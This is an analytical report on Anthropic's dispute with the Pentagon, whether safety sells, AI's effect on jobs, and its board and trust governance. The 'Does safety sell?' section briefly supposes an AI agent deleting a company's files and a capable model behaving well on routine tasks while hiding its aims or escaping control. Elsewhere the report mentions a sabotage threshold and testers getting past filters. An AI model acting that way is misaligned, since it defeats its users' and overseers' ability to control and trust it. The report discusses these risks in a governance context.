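In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic had no way to access, change or switch off a model once the military was running it. The Pentagon then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but Lin saw no evidence that it would. She also found that the Pentagon had not shown that it considered less drastic measures, as the law requires. The Pentagon could have chosen another supplier, and Lin's ruling left it free to do so.

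The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but ruled them irrelevant under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as replying to the point about access that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two rulings are largely compatible. But they conflict over free speech, because Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public.

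Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that the ruling would give Anthropic's likely replacement a choice between obeying the Secretary and risking the same label. If she is right, the ruling means that any AI company that limits how the military may use its model would risk its reputation and its business with contractors, as well as the contract itself.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse predicted that day that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive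 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The exclusion is still in effect. By September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work off Claude, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

Anthropic's run rate still grew roughly fivefold between January and May, and government lawyers cited its rising valuation as a sign that the company had not suffered. Lin replied that she had blocked the contractor ban in March, before it could take full effect. Anthropic could evidently withstand losing the Pentagon as a customer, but its growth doesn't show that it could have withstood losing the Pentagon's contractors too. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the fight could still lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, whoever wins in court.

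### How OpenAI and Google relaxed their bans

OpenAI and Google once had broader military bans than the one that got Anthropic into trouble. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted that phrase but kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons or harm people. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It removed the promise in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

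By 2026, the Pentagon wanted more than the removal of old bans, and in January Hegseth ordered it to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. In February, he told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called that deal's safety measures "safety theater". As an angry competitor, he was a poor judge of OpenAI's contract, though he did know what the Pentagon had been demanding. By June, the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

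Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of two uses but did not necessarily prevent either use. Even while the Pentagon was a customer, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or block a forbidden use, so the restrictions depended on the Pentagon's willingness to follow its contract. But the refusal forced a public argument about surveillance and autonomous weapons, which a quiet concession would not have done.

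All three companies loosened their military rules as the market grew. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions, but unlike the others, it kept two after a major customer had made clear what it would lose by keeping them.

### Does safety sell?

Anthropic has long hoped that companies would compete on safety. It warns about AI more prominently than its rivals do and now earns more than OpenAI, but this may not be evidence that caution wins customers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead largely to an early focus on business customers, and a company that sells good coding tools to businesses could grow quickly regardless of its views on extinction risk.

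Market-share figures cannot show whether caution loses customers or wins them, because they don't record why customers bought. Some also come from interested parties, such as the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which publishes widely quoted surveys of business spending on AI and owns a stake in Anthropic. Better evidence would be customers who paid more, or gave up a useful feature, to get stronger protection against catastrophe. There is little sign of such customers, and when Anthropic asked businesses to give up some privacy for that purpose, many refused.

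Customers do pay for protection against harm to themselves. Anthropic spent 18 months in government vetting to get a Top Secret clearance for its facilities before it could work on classified projects. It also obtained high-level approvals for the security of government data in the cloud. These measures cost money, but they opened a market that a less secure company could not enter.

Customers value reliability for a similar reason. An AI agent that ignores its instructions can delete a company's files, so work that makes Claude follow instructions improves the product. Some of that work may also make a future, more capable model less likely to escape control. But customers mostly notice frequent failures, so a model that behaved well on a million ordinary tasks would satisfy them until the one critical occasion when it hid its aims.

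Amodei's stories about new employees suggest that a reputation for caution also helps Anthropic recruit. During the Pentagon dispute, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which is unusual for competitors' staff. Skilled researchers are scarce, so this appeal to researchers may be worth more to Anthropic than any customer's approval of its safety policy, though its value is hard to measure.

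### Who pays for protection against catastrophe?

Buyers' indifference to catastrophic risk does not mean they are careless or think the risk is imaginary. Suppose a weapons filter lowers the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in a thousand, which makes it worth $10 billion a year to the world. A business that would suffer one hundred-thousandth of the damage gains $100,000 a year from the filter. If the filter adds 1% to that business's $1 million annual AI bill, it costs the business $10,000, so the business is better off if the filter exists.

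But the business gets the same $100,000 of protection if it buys from a rival, because the filter works by stopping somebody else from misusing Claude. Its cheapest choice is to leave and let Anthropic's other customers pay. Every customer can reason the same way, even if all of them would be better off with the filter. (These numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds for any safeguard that mainly protects outsiders.)

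The seller doesn't bear the full cost of a disaster either. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A company can lose no more than it owns, so victims and governments would bear the rest.

| Safeguard | Who mainly benefits | What it costs the customer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security for customers' data | Customers | Very little | Opened government markets |
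| Following instructions reliably | Customers | Nothing | Makes the product better |
| Biological-weapons filters | Outsiders | About 500 refusals per million requests | Anthropic kept them |
| Keeping data for 30 days | Outsiders | Privacy | Anthropic gave it up within three months |
| Ban on two military uses | Outsiders | Uses that the Pentagon wanted | Anthropic kept it and lost the Pentagon's business |

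The first two safeguards attract customers, and the third doesn't drive them away because it is cheap and most never notice it. The last two lose business. Anthropic kept the military ban because its leaders were willing to accept that loss, which was easier when the other 99% of the business was growing. It gave up the data rule when the business customers who provide most of its revenue objected.

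Customers will probably resist filters against hacking more than filters against biological weapons. Few paying customers need detailed help with dangerous viruses, but many programmers search for security flaws to fix them, and their requests look much like an attacker's. A filter strict enough to stop attacks would therefore also block valuable work. In November 2026, Anthropic was already delaying some releases because its misuse filters were inadequate. If a law required similar filters from every developer, companies would lose less business over them, since customers could not avoid them by switching to a rival, but the filters would still block some legitimate programming work.

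## Can a company warn of mass job losses while selling the tools that may cause them?

Customers pay for a model's ability to do people's jobs, unlike its ability to help with weapons, because a model that can do an analyst's work unaided is a better product. Anthropic could not filter out this ability without making Claude much less useful, yet its chief executive has given some of the AI industry's most alarming warnings about job losses.

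### Amodei's forecast and its revisions

In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces Amodei's later statements. In January 2026, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned that it could create a lasting underclass of unemployed or very low-paid people. By May he was more hopeful, arguing that when AI does 90% of a job, people spend all their time on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he was pessimistic again, writing that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

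The hopeful version depends on demand. If each worker does ten times as much, an employer needs the same number of workers only if its customers want about ten times as much work. That is plausible for software, which many companies would buy more of if it were cheaper, but not for tax returns, because few people need more of them. The argument also fails once AI can do the last 10% of the work, so the May and June statements may describe an earlier and a later stage of the same process.

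The period in Amodei's 2025 forecast runs from May 2026 to May 2030. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, so the fastest version has already failed, but the slowest has more than three years left.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", and he didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He pointed out that no occupation in the government's database has all its tasks handled by Claude, and that complicated work still needs people to direct the AI and catch its mistakes. Lichtenberg treats this as a rebuttal of Amodei, but McCrory was describing only the present and the next twelve months. If McCrory and Amodei are both right, the job losses have to come between July 2027 and May 2030.

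In September, Anthropic's economists modelled three possible paths to 2030. The figures below come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

| Scenario | Share of work using AI | Economy, compared with no AI | Unemployment | White-collar employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% larger | Little effect | Little effect |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% larger | 4.6% | Down about 4% |
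| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% larger | Nearly 12% | Down more than 20% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches the range Amodei gave in 2025, and the economists did not say how likely it is. They expect the next year or two to show which path the economy is on. Their model leaves out recessions and robots that do physical work, both of which could make unemployment worse. It also leaves out political opposition, which could slow everything down.

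In June, the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (2026), relaying a Business Insider report, wrote that Altman, Amodei and other AI executives were talking less about unemployment and more about productivity and new opportunities as their companies prepared to sell shares.

Some critics think the forecasts were wrong from the start. Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn’t Nigh*, argues that nobody has shown generative AI to be displacing knowledge workers on a large scale, or even to be capable of it. The claim about current replacement has more support than the claim about what AI can do, since software companies already use AI for much of their programming.

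### A market measured in salaries

Anthropic's prospectus, quoted by Scherer, values the work that knowledge workers did worldwide in 2025 at more than $40 trillion. Before the filing, the Wall Street Journal had reported a figure of more than $30 trillion for the company's "total addressable market", the yearly revenue it would have if it won every possible sale. To explain the reasoning, the investor Alex Brunicki told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, that the market for a tool that does a job from start to finish is "essentially the labor market for that work output". The newsletter editor Fred Hickey called the $30 trillion claim absurd, since the whole US economy produces about $32.5 trillion a year.

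The prospectus describes making knowledge workers more productive. Scherer takes this to mean that Anthropic thinks AI could do virtually all of their work, which goes further than the wording. Anthropic reportedly aims for nearly $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, but that doesn't require mass replacement either, since it is 0.5% of $40 trillion. The share of work affected would be larger than that, because customers buy a labour-saving tool when it costs less than the labour. If they paid ten cents for each dollar of work saved (an invented figure), $200 billion in sales would correspond to $2 trillion of work, or 5% of the $40 trillion. Employers could use the savings to cut staff or to do more.

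Investors have taken the possibility of replacement seriously. In February 2026, plugins for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, contributed to a fall in software companies' shares, and the worry spread to professional services. ION Analytics reports that investors feared companies would use such tools to produce their own legal documents and financial research.

Several large employers have attributed job cuts to AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* lists 16,000 cuts that Amazon announced in January 2026, more than 15,000 planned at Meta, about 4,000 at the payments company Block (40% of its staff) and about 1,600 at the software company Atlassian. These announcements are poor evidence of AI's actual effect on jobs, because an employer that hired too many people can blame AI to sound efficient rather than careless. The newsletter cites a Fortune article arguing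 that companies exaggerate AI's role to please investors.

In its Economic Policy Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) asks businesses to plan how to use the time AI saves "rather than defaulting to headcount reductions". It offers them training and tools to measure how well their staff use AI. The framework does not mention turning away a customer that buys Claude so it can dismiss people.

### What the payroll data show about young workers

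The best-known measurements come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* by three Stanford economists (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They used anonymous records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, to follow a fixed set of employers from January 2021 to June 2026. These employers had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then compared employment in each group by age.

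Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the three least exposed. If employment in the most exposed jobs had grown at the same rate, they would now have 110 young workers for every 100 they had at the start. They have 89, a shortfall of about 19%. Nearly half of that shortfall is growth that didn't happen. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

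Experienced workers show no such gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. Employers adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people, and base pay changed little. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or grew where people use it to help them work.

That last comparison relies on the Anthropic Economic Index, in which Anthropic classifies what people ask Claude to do. The index is the company's most useful contribution to this research, but even the leading outside study therefore depends on the seller's data for one of its main findings. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*, a review of 28 widely cited publications, warns that some of the most cited use only AI companies' data, which can't show what happened to workers.

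### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and say they do not estimate AI's causal effect. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a plain-language summary, presents evidence for and against AI as the cause. The employment gap for young workers remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, so a slump in the technology industry doesn't fully explain it. The gap also kept growing long after interest rates peaked, which makes high borrowing costs a weaker explanation.

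On the other hand, some exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT. The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and it shrinks when the economists account for education. That could mean graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so education may itself make young workers replaceable.

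In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu used a government household survey to compare unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 with unemployment among older graduates and young people without a degree. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' relative unemployment. Including people who want a job but whom the official definition leaves out raised the graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader measure also showed no significant increase in 2026.

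Both results can be true. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop instead isn't counted in the exposed occupation, but isn't unemployed either. The household survey is also less precise because it covers few people in any narrow group, so it could miss a modest effect.

At Anthropic, McCrory found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic's March labour study found that businesses use AI for only a fraction of the work it could do (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*). If so, small effects today may reflect slow adoption more than the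 technology's limits.

Workers also report few job losses from AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in summer 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and about 9% thought AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement. But people don't always know why they lost a job, and the survey couldn't count jobs that employers never advertised.

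National totals cannot settle whether AI is costing jobs, because unemployment also depends on interest rates, trade and many other factors. Workers' share of national income fell to a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, as Axios notes, but it had been declining since long before ChatGPT. Overall, the evidence counts against the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment, and gives some support to the claim that it has made it harder to start an office career. Amodei warned about the second effect first, though it is far smaller than he forecast.

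### No amount of job loss triggers a safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Of the four thresholds in version 3.0, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems, and one concerns automated research. None of the main changes since then concerns jobs, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for jobs either.

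The policy's research threshold comes closest to covering job losses, but it concerns discoveries made so fast that they threaten international security, regardless of what happens to researchers' jobs. If Anthropic concluded that the next Claude would push unemployment to 15%, the policy would not require it to add safeguards or delay the release for that reason. A permanent underclass might count as "destabilization" in the ordinary sense of the word, but Anthropic says it addresses concerns outside the policy through its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society.

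There are good reasons to treat job losses differently from the risk of biological weapons. Anthropic can test what a model knows about viruses before releasing it, whereas job losses depend on what thousands of employers do afterwards. They show up in statistics months later, when customers may be using several companies' models. Higher productivity also normally eliminates some jobs, and it isn't obvious that an AI company should decide how many losses are too many. A weapons filter doesn't require that kind of decision, because any pandemic is unacceptable.

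These arguments count against making a company stop selling when unemployment reaches a fixed level, but they don't rule out a milder response. If a measure of job displacement passed a chosen level, a company could delay features that let agents work unsupervised in the affected occupations, stop offering discounts for automating that work, or pay into a fund for the people affected. This table pairs real readings with invented trigger levels.

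| Possible trigger | Latest reading | Would it have been set off? |
|---|---|---|
| National unemployment of 5% | 4.2% in June 2026 | No |
| Young workers in exposed jobs 15% behind their peers, in ADP data | 19% in June 2026 | Yes, by July 2025 |
| A significant relative rise in recent graduates' unemployment | None found in summer 2026 | No |
| 5% of workers saying they lost a job to AI | About 3% in August 2026 | No |

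The choice of measure would largely determine when a trigger took effect, and a company that chose its own would be tempted to pick one that reacts late. The ADP measure reacts early but might also pick up changes that AI didn't cause. A false alarm would do less harm if the trigger released money or required a public explanation than if it halted sales.

Anthropic would support slowing displacement only if unemployment reached about 10%. It would then back government rules and incentives that manage how quickly firms replace workers, provided they applied to every firm. A company that slows down alone, it says, "simply cedes the market to those that do not". Anthropic used the same collective-action argument to justify dropping its promise to pause. The argument is at least as strong here, because employers can easily switch to a rival's model.

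The timing is harder to defend. Ten percent is the bottom of the range Amodei forecast in 2025, so Anthropic would support slowing automation only once the lower end of his forecast had come true. Elsewhere, the framework calls for the government to start giving people savings accounts now, because money needs years to grow and the policy "must start before disruption is visible". The same concern applies to rules on the pace of automation, which would also take a long time to write and pass.

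### Taxes, accounts and $350 million

Most of what Anthropic proposes is for governments to do. Its framework matches policies to three levels of unemployment.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts for every American, partly funded with shares in AI companies; wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take worse-paid jobs; tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff; training grants |
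| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance that starts automatically; help for hard-hit industries; monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support; possible taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use; possible basic income or public investment funds |

Anthropic is fairly open about the weaknesses of these ideas. It notes that wage insurance did well in American research but less well in Canada and Germany, that the evidence on traditional government retraining is mixed, and that tax credits for keeping staff can prop up unproductive firms. If AI becomes a general substitute for labour, the job a worker retrains for may not last much longer than the old one. Anthropic accepts that retraining and job matching may not be enough to restore full employment in such an economy.

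Anthropic's own spending on the problem has grown quickly. In June 2025 it offered academics grants of $10,000 to $50,000 (SiliconANGLE, *New Anthropic initiative will fund research into the economic impact of AI*, 2025). A year later it promised $200 million for an Economic Futures Research Fund and $150 million for a national fellowship (Huamani, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, 2026). The $350 million total is less than two days of Anthropic's revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026.

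Neither sum goes directly to people who lose their jobs. According to Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), the $200 million will pay outside researchers to study, among other things, how firms can shape AI's impact on workers and how to prepare people for the transition. This research could be worth the money, since a government that chose the wrong programme might waste far more. The fellowship, Claude Corps, will place 1,000 people in nonprofits to help those organisations use AI, at an average cost of $150,000 per fellow. It will give some young people jobs and also create new users of AI.

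*Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) quotes the objection that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". DeVaan, a critic, told WOKV that governments should research AI's benefits and harms themselves instead of leaving it to AI companies. Anthropic partly agrees. Its framework calls for better official statistics and would require AI companies, including Anthropic, to report how customers use their models and what happens to workers.

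OpenAI's Altman met Senator Bernie Sanders in 2026 to discuss a more direct way of sharing the profits, a wealth fund through which the public would own part of companies such as OpenAI. Amodei suggested funding a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. Either plan would contribute much more than any research fund, but both depend on Congress.

### Can the gains be shared?

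Defenders of automation reply that a richer economy can compensate everyone who loses. Anthropic's extreme scenario suggests that the money would exist. If the economy would produce 100 without AI, with 60 going to workers and 40 to investors, it produces 132 in the scenario, but the workers' share falls from 60% to 45%. Workers then get 59.4, almost what they would have had without AI, and investors get 72.6. A government could tax investors enough to make every worker better off and still leave investors with a large gain.

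It would not happen automatically. In the United States, labour is taxed much more heavily than capital. If the rates were, for illustration, 30% and 15%, tax revenue would rise by about 20% but fall from 24% of the economy to about 22%, while many more people needed support. The government would have to change the tax system against the wishes of investors who had just become much richer, probably including Anthropic's shareholders.

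Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but it names no amount and can't promise that other companies or a future Congress will agree. The possibility of compensation is therefore a good argument for letting AI spread if governments act, but a weaker defence of selling it now and hoping that they will.

### Is a warning enough?

Amodei wrote in his June essay that he wasn't trying to be a "prophet of doom" and wanted governments and businesses to have "the best chance to adapt and respond". His warning helps them if they listen, and a company that kept quiet about what it expected would deserve more blame than one that gave a warning.

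But a warning helps only people who can act on it. When a drug company prints side effects on a packet, patients can decide not to take the drug. A 23-year-old whose first job is never advertised can't refuse Anthropic's product, because the customer is the employer, who saves money by using it. So the warning can discharge any responsibility Anthropic has towards the people at risk only if it gets a government to act.

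Amodei argues that AI may replace human labour in general and that the job losses may last, so he cannot defend Anthropic by comparing it to the makers of earlier technologies. Somebody who expects AI to resemble those technologies, and most people to find other work, can make a good case that Anthropic owes these workers nothing special. They can point out that the makers of tractors and spreadsheets destroyed jobs too, and that society did not expect them to support every farmhand or bookkeeper. They can add that employers decide whom to dismiss and governments decide how to treat the unemployed.

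Workers' interests count for a little more in law than that defence suggests. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct", which plausibly includes people who lose their jobs because of its products. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticises the prospectus for listing job displacement as a risk to Anthropic without counting the harm to anyone else, and wants the company to file a "Public Risk Statement" covering that harm. The statement could at least report how many positions Anthropic's largest customers had cut or left unfilled after adopting Claude, which outsiders currently have to guess from payroll records.

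The argument that rivals would sell the same tools anyway is especially strong for jobs, because most displaced workers would be no better off if their employers had bought from OpenAI. But a company is still responsible for how it sells the tools, and Anthropic probably affects how fast offices automate because of its lead among business customers.

Some critics suspect that the forecast is advertising. ION Analytics called the January essay "a terrific sales pitch" for a company about to go public. It could work as one whatever Amodei intended, since law firms that believe Claude may soon replace junior lawyers have a reason to buy it. But critics have used the share sale to explain both the alarm in January and the softer tone in June, and an explanation that fits opposite behaviour is weak evidence of motive. The warnings also carry a political risk, because voters who fear for their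 jobs may support restrictions on the companies responsible. A Quinnipiac poll cited by TechEquity found that 70% of Americans expect AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% about a year earlier.

Anthropic is better judged by whether it supports measures that would cost it money before the job losses arrive than by its motives. It has called for mandatory reporting on workforce effects, which would cost it a little, and proposed funding savings accounts with shares in AI companies, which could cost it more. A levy on AI use would fall most directly on its sales, but Anthropic lists this only as a possible response to record unemployment, and says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that situation.

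## Who inside a company can put safety ahead of profit?

A company puts safety ahead of profit only if the people in charge choose to, and Anthropic has unusual rules about who is in charge. A trust with no financial stake elects most of Anthropic's board, while the seven founders control just over half of the other shareholder votes. OpenAI answers to a charitable foundation, and Google DeepMind to the management of an ordinary corporation.

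### What public benefit law asks of directors

Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' interests, the interests of the people the company affects and the company's stated public benefit, but it doesn't say how much weight each deserves. A board can therefore defend holding back a dangerous model by citing the people it might hurt, or defend releasing it by citing shareholders and perhaps the public benefit too, since Anthropic argues that its commercial success helps make AI safer.

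Courts also give directors wide discretion. They meet their duty if they are well informed, have no personal conflict of interest and don't make a decision that no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself count as a conflict, so a founder with $20 billion of Anthropic stock can vote on whether to delay a launch that would raise the stock's price.

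Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit. In a listed company, they must own 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million would buy about 24,100 shares, which many investment funds could easily hold. But most funds buy shares to make money, and a person harmed by a model can't sue under this rule unless they are a shareholder. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit.

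Judges would also struggle to apply most of these missions. The venture capital firm Variant notes in *AI Governance* that the egg producer Vital Farms lists "bringing joy to our customers" as a public benefit. Anthropic's "responsible development" of AI is a more serious aim, but a judge would still have to decide whether six more weeks of testing was part of it.

Public benefit corporation law helps a board that wants to be careful. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner for a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the harm to the public against the price. Directors of ordinary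 companies already have wide discretion over launch dates, because they can say that caution protects the company's long-term value. Public benefit status therefore matters most when the company is for sale or when a shareholder accuses the board of giving up profit.

Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its legal form permits directors to weigh public interests but doesn't make them directly accountable for doing so. It created the Trust to help fill that gap.

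### Who elects Anthropic's board?

Anthropic has five classes of share. The details below come from its prospectus and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
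| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on general matters, including directors the Trust does not elect | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the Trust's directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

Under its original design, the Trust elected one of five directors, rising to three as time passed or the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It also had a right to advance notice of certain major board actions. Most accounts now say, correctly, that it elects four of seven directors, but this overstates its power.

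As Ortutay explains, the Trust chooses three directors freely, and the other shareholders, in practice the founders, choose three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. If the Trust's three directors want to delay a launch and the founders' three don't, the deciding vote goes to someone both sides accepted. The Trust cannot replace that director on its own if it dislikes the result.

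The Trust's influence also depends on who the trustees are. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October. The trustees are experienced and independent, but none made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees without technical training depend heavily on what others tell them about a model, so it helps that, since April 2026, Anthropic must brief them regularly and they can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report.

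The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, said this could preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

### Can anyone overrule the Trust?

Before the share sale, a supermajority of stockholders could end the Trust and dismiss the directors it had appointed. Fried and Reiter (2026) call this power a "kill switch" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, thought it made the arrangement workable because trustees who could lose their positions would not push investors too far.

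Investors can no longer dissolve the Trust without the founders. NPR reports that doing so now takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes the employee shares as a planned tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The employees' votes may matter a good deal. If the founders' 50.1% counted towards the shareholder majority, the shareholder vote would add almost nothing to the founders' own approval.

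The need for all seven founders to agree is an obstacle, because a single founder who sides with the trustees can save the Trust. The founders' share is easier to use for ordinary decisions, such as electing directors, which need only a majority of the founders. Without a majority, the share is voted in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares. If three founders backed a candidate, three opposed the candidate and one abstained, the result would be decided by ordinary shareholders, who normally cannot affect any result.

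Shareholders who think the company is ignoring the Trust's rules will find it hard to enforce them. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) says that an outside investor or group needs at least 10% of the relevant voting shares, must have held them for a year and must keep them until the lawsuit ends. At November's prices, that would probably cost tens of billions of dollars, compared with $2 million for a suit over the public benefit. The trustees, the company and the founders have separate rights to enforce the agreement. If the founders and the company broke it, only the trustees would be left to object, unless very large investors joined them.

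### Who could stop a risky release?

Suppose that Anthropic has a new model ready in early March. It knows much more about viruses than its predecessor, and testers keep getting past its filters. The safety team wants six more weeks. Large customers are expecting the model, and the delay would cost $1.5 billion in sales and make the company miss a revenue target. (The case and its figures are invented.)

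If Amodei sides with the safety team, the delay is easy. Public shareholders can't vote him out, and the law protects directors who back him. A $1.5 billion loss would be painful but affordable, at about 9% of one quarter's revenue.

The case is harder when Amodei wants to launch. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The officer could refuse to agree, but Sharma asks how the company would settle such a disagreement, and an officer who works under the chief executive is in a weak position to win it.

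The next step depends on the reason Amodei gives. He could argue that the filters are weak but that Claude would add little danger because rivals' models already offer the same help. That argument relies heavily on marginal risk, so both the board and the Trust would have to approve the Risk Report. The trustees could then reject the report themselves, without replacing any directors.

He could instead argue that the filters are good enough, which doesn't require the Trust's approval even if the evidence is thin. The policy therefore makes it harder to proceed after admitting that the safeguards are weak than after judging them optimistically. An executive in a hurry would have a reason to prefer the optimistic judgment, and would also help decide how heavily the report relied on marginal risk. The trustees could ask outsiders to review the report, but a review takes time, and asking for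 one doesn't stop a launch.

The board could also order a delay, since directors can overrule or dismiss a chief executive. It has a committee for safety and risk. But Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to bring a release decision to the board. Somebody would have to tell the directors, and four of the seven would have to agree before the launch date. Daniela Amodei chairs the board, and Dario Amodei is also a member.

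If the directors let the launch go ahead, the Trust could replace three of them, but the new directors might arrive after the model was on sale. As Gadinis told Ortutay, the Trust cannot make everyday decisions for the directors, and it might not be able to remove a majority. It is better suited to correcting a slow drift away from the company's mission, which it can do over several years by choosing different directors.

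Sharma proposes rules that would help in such a case. A company would write down who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it and who can override it, and would record the reasons for an override before the release. The finance chief would also model a 90-day delay before anyone approved a launch, to find out whether it would cause a financial crisis. This is sensible, because people are more likely to impose a pause if they already know that the company can afford it.

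### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI has a stronger formal safety check. Since the company restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has owned 26% of the business and had the power to appoint and remove every director. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

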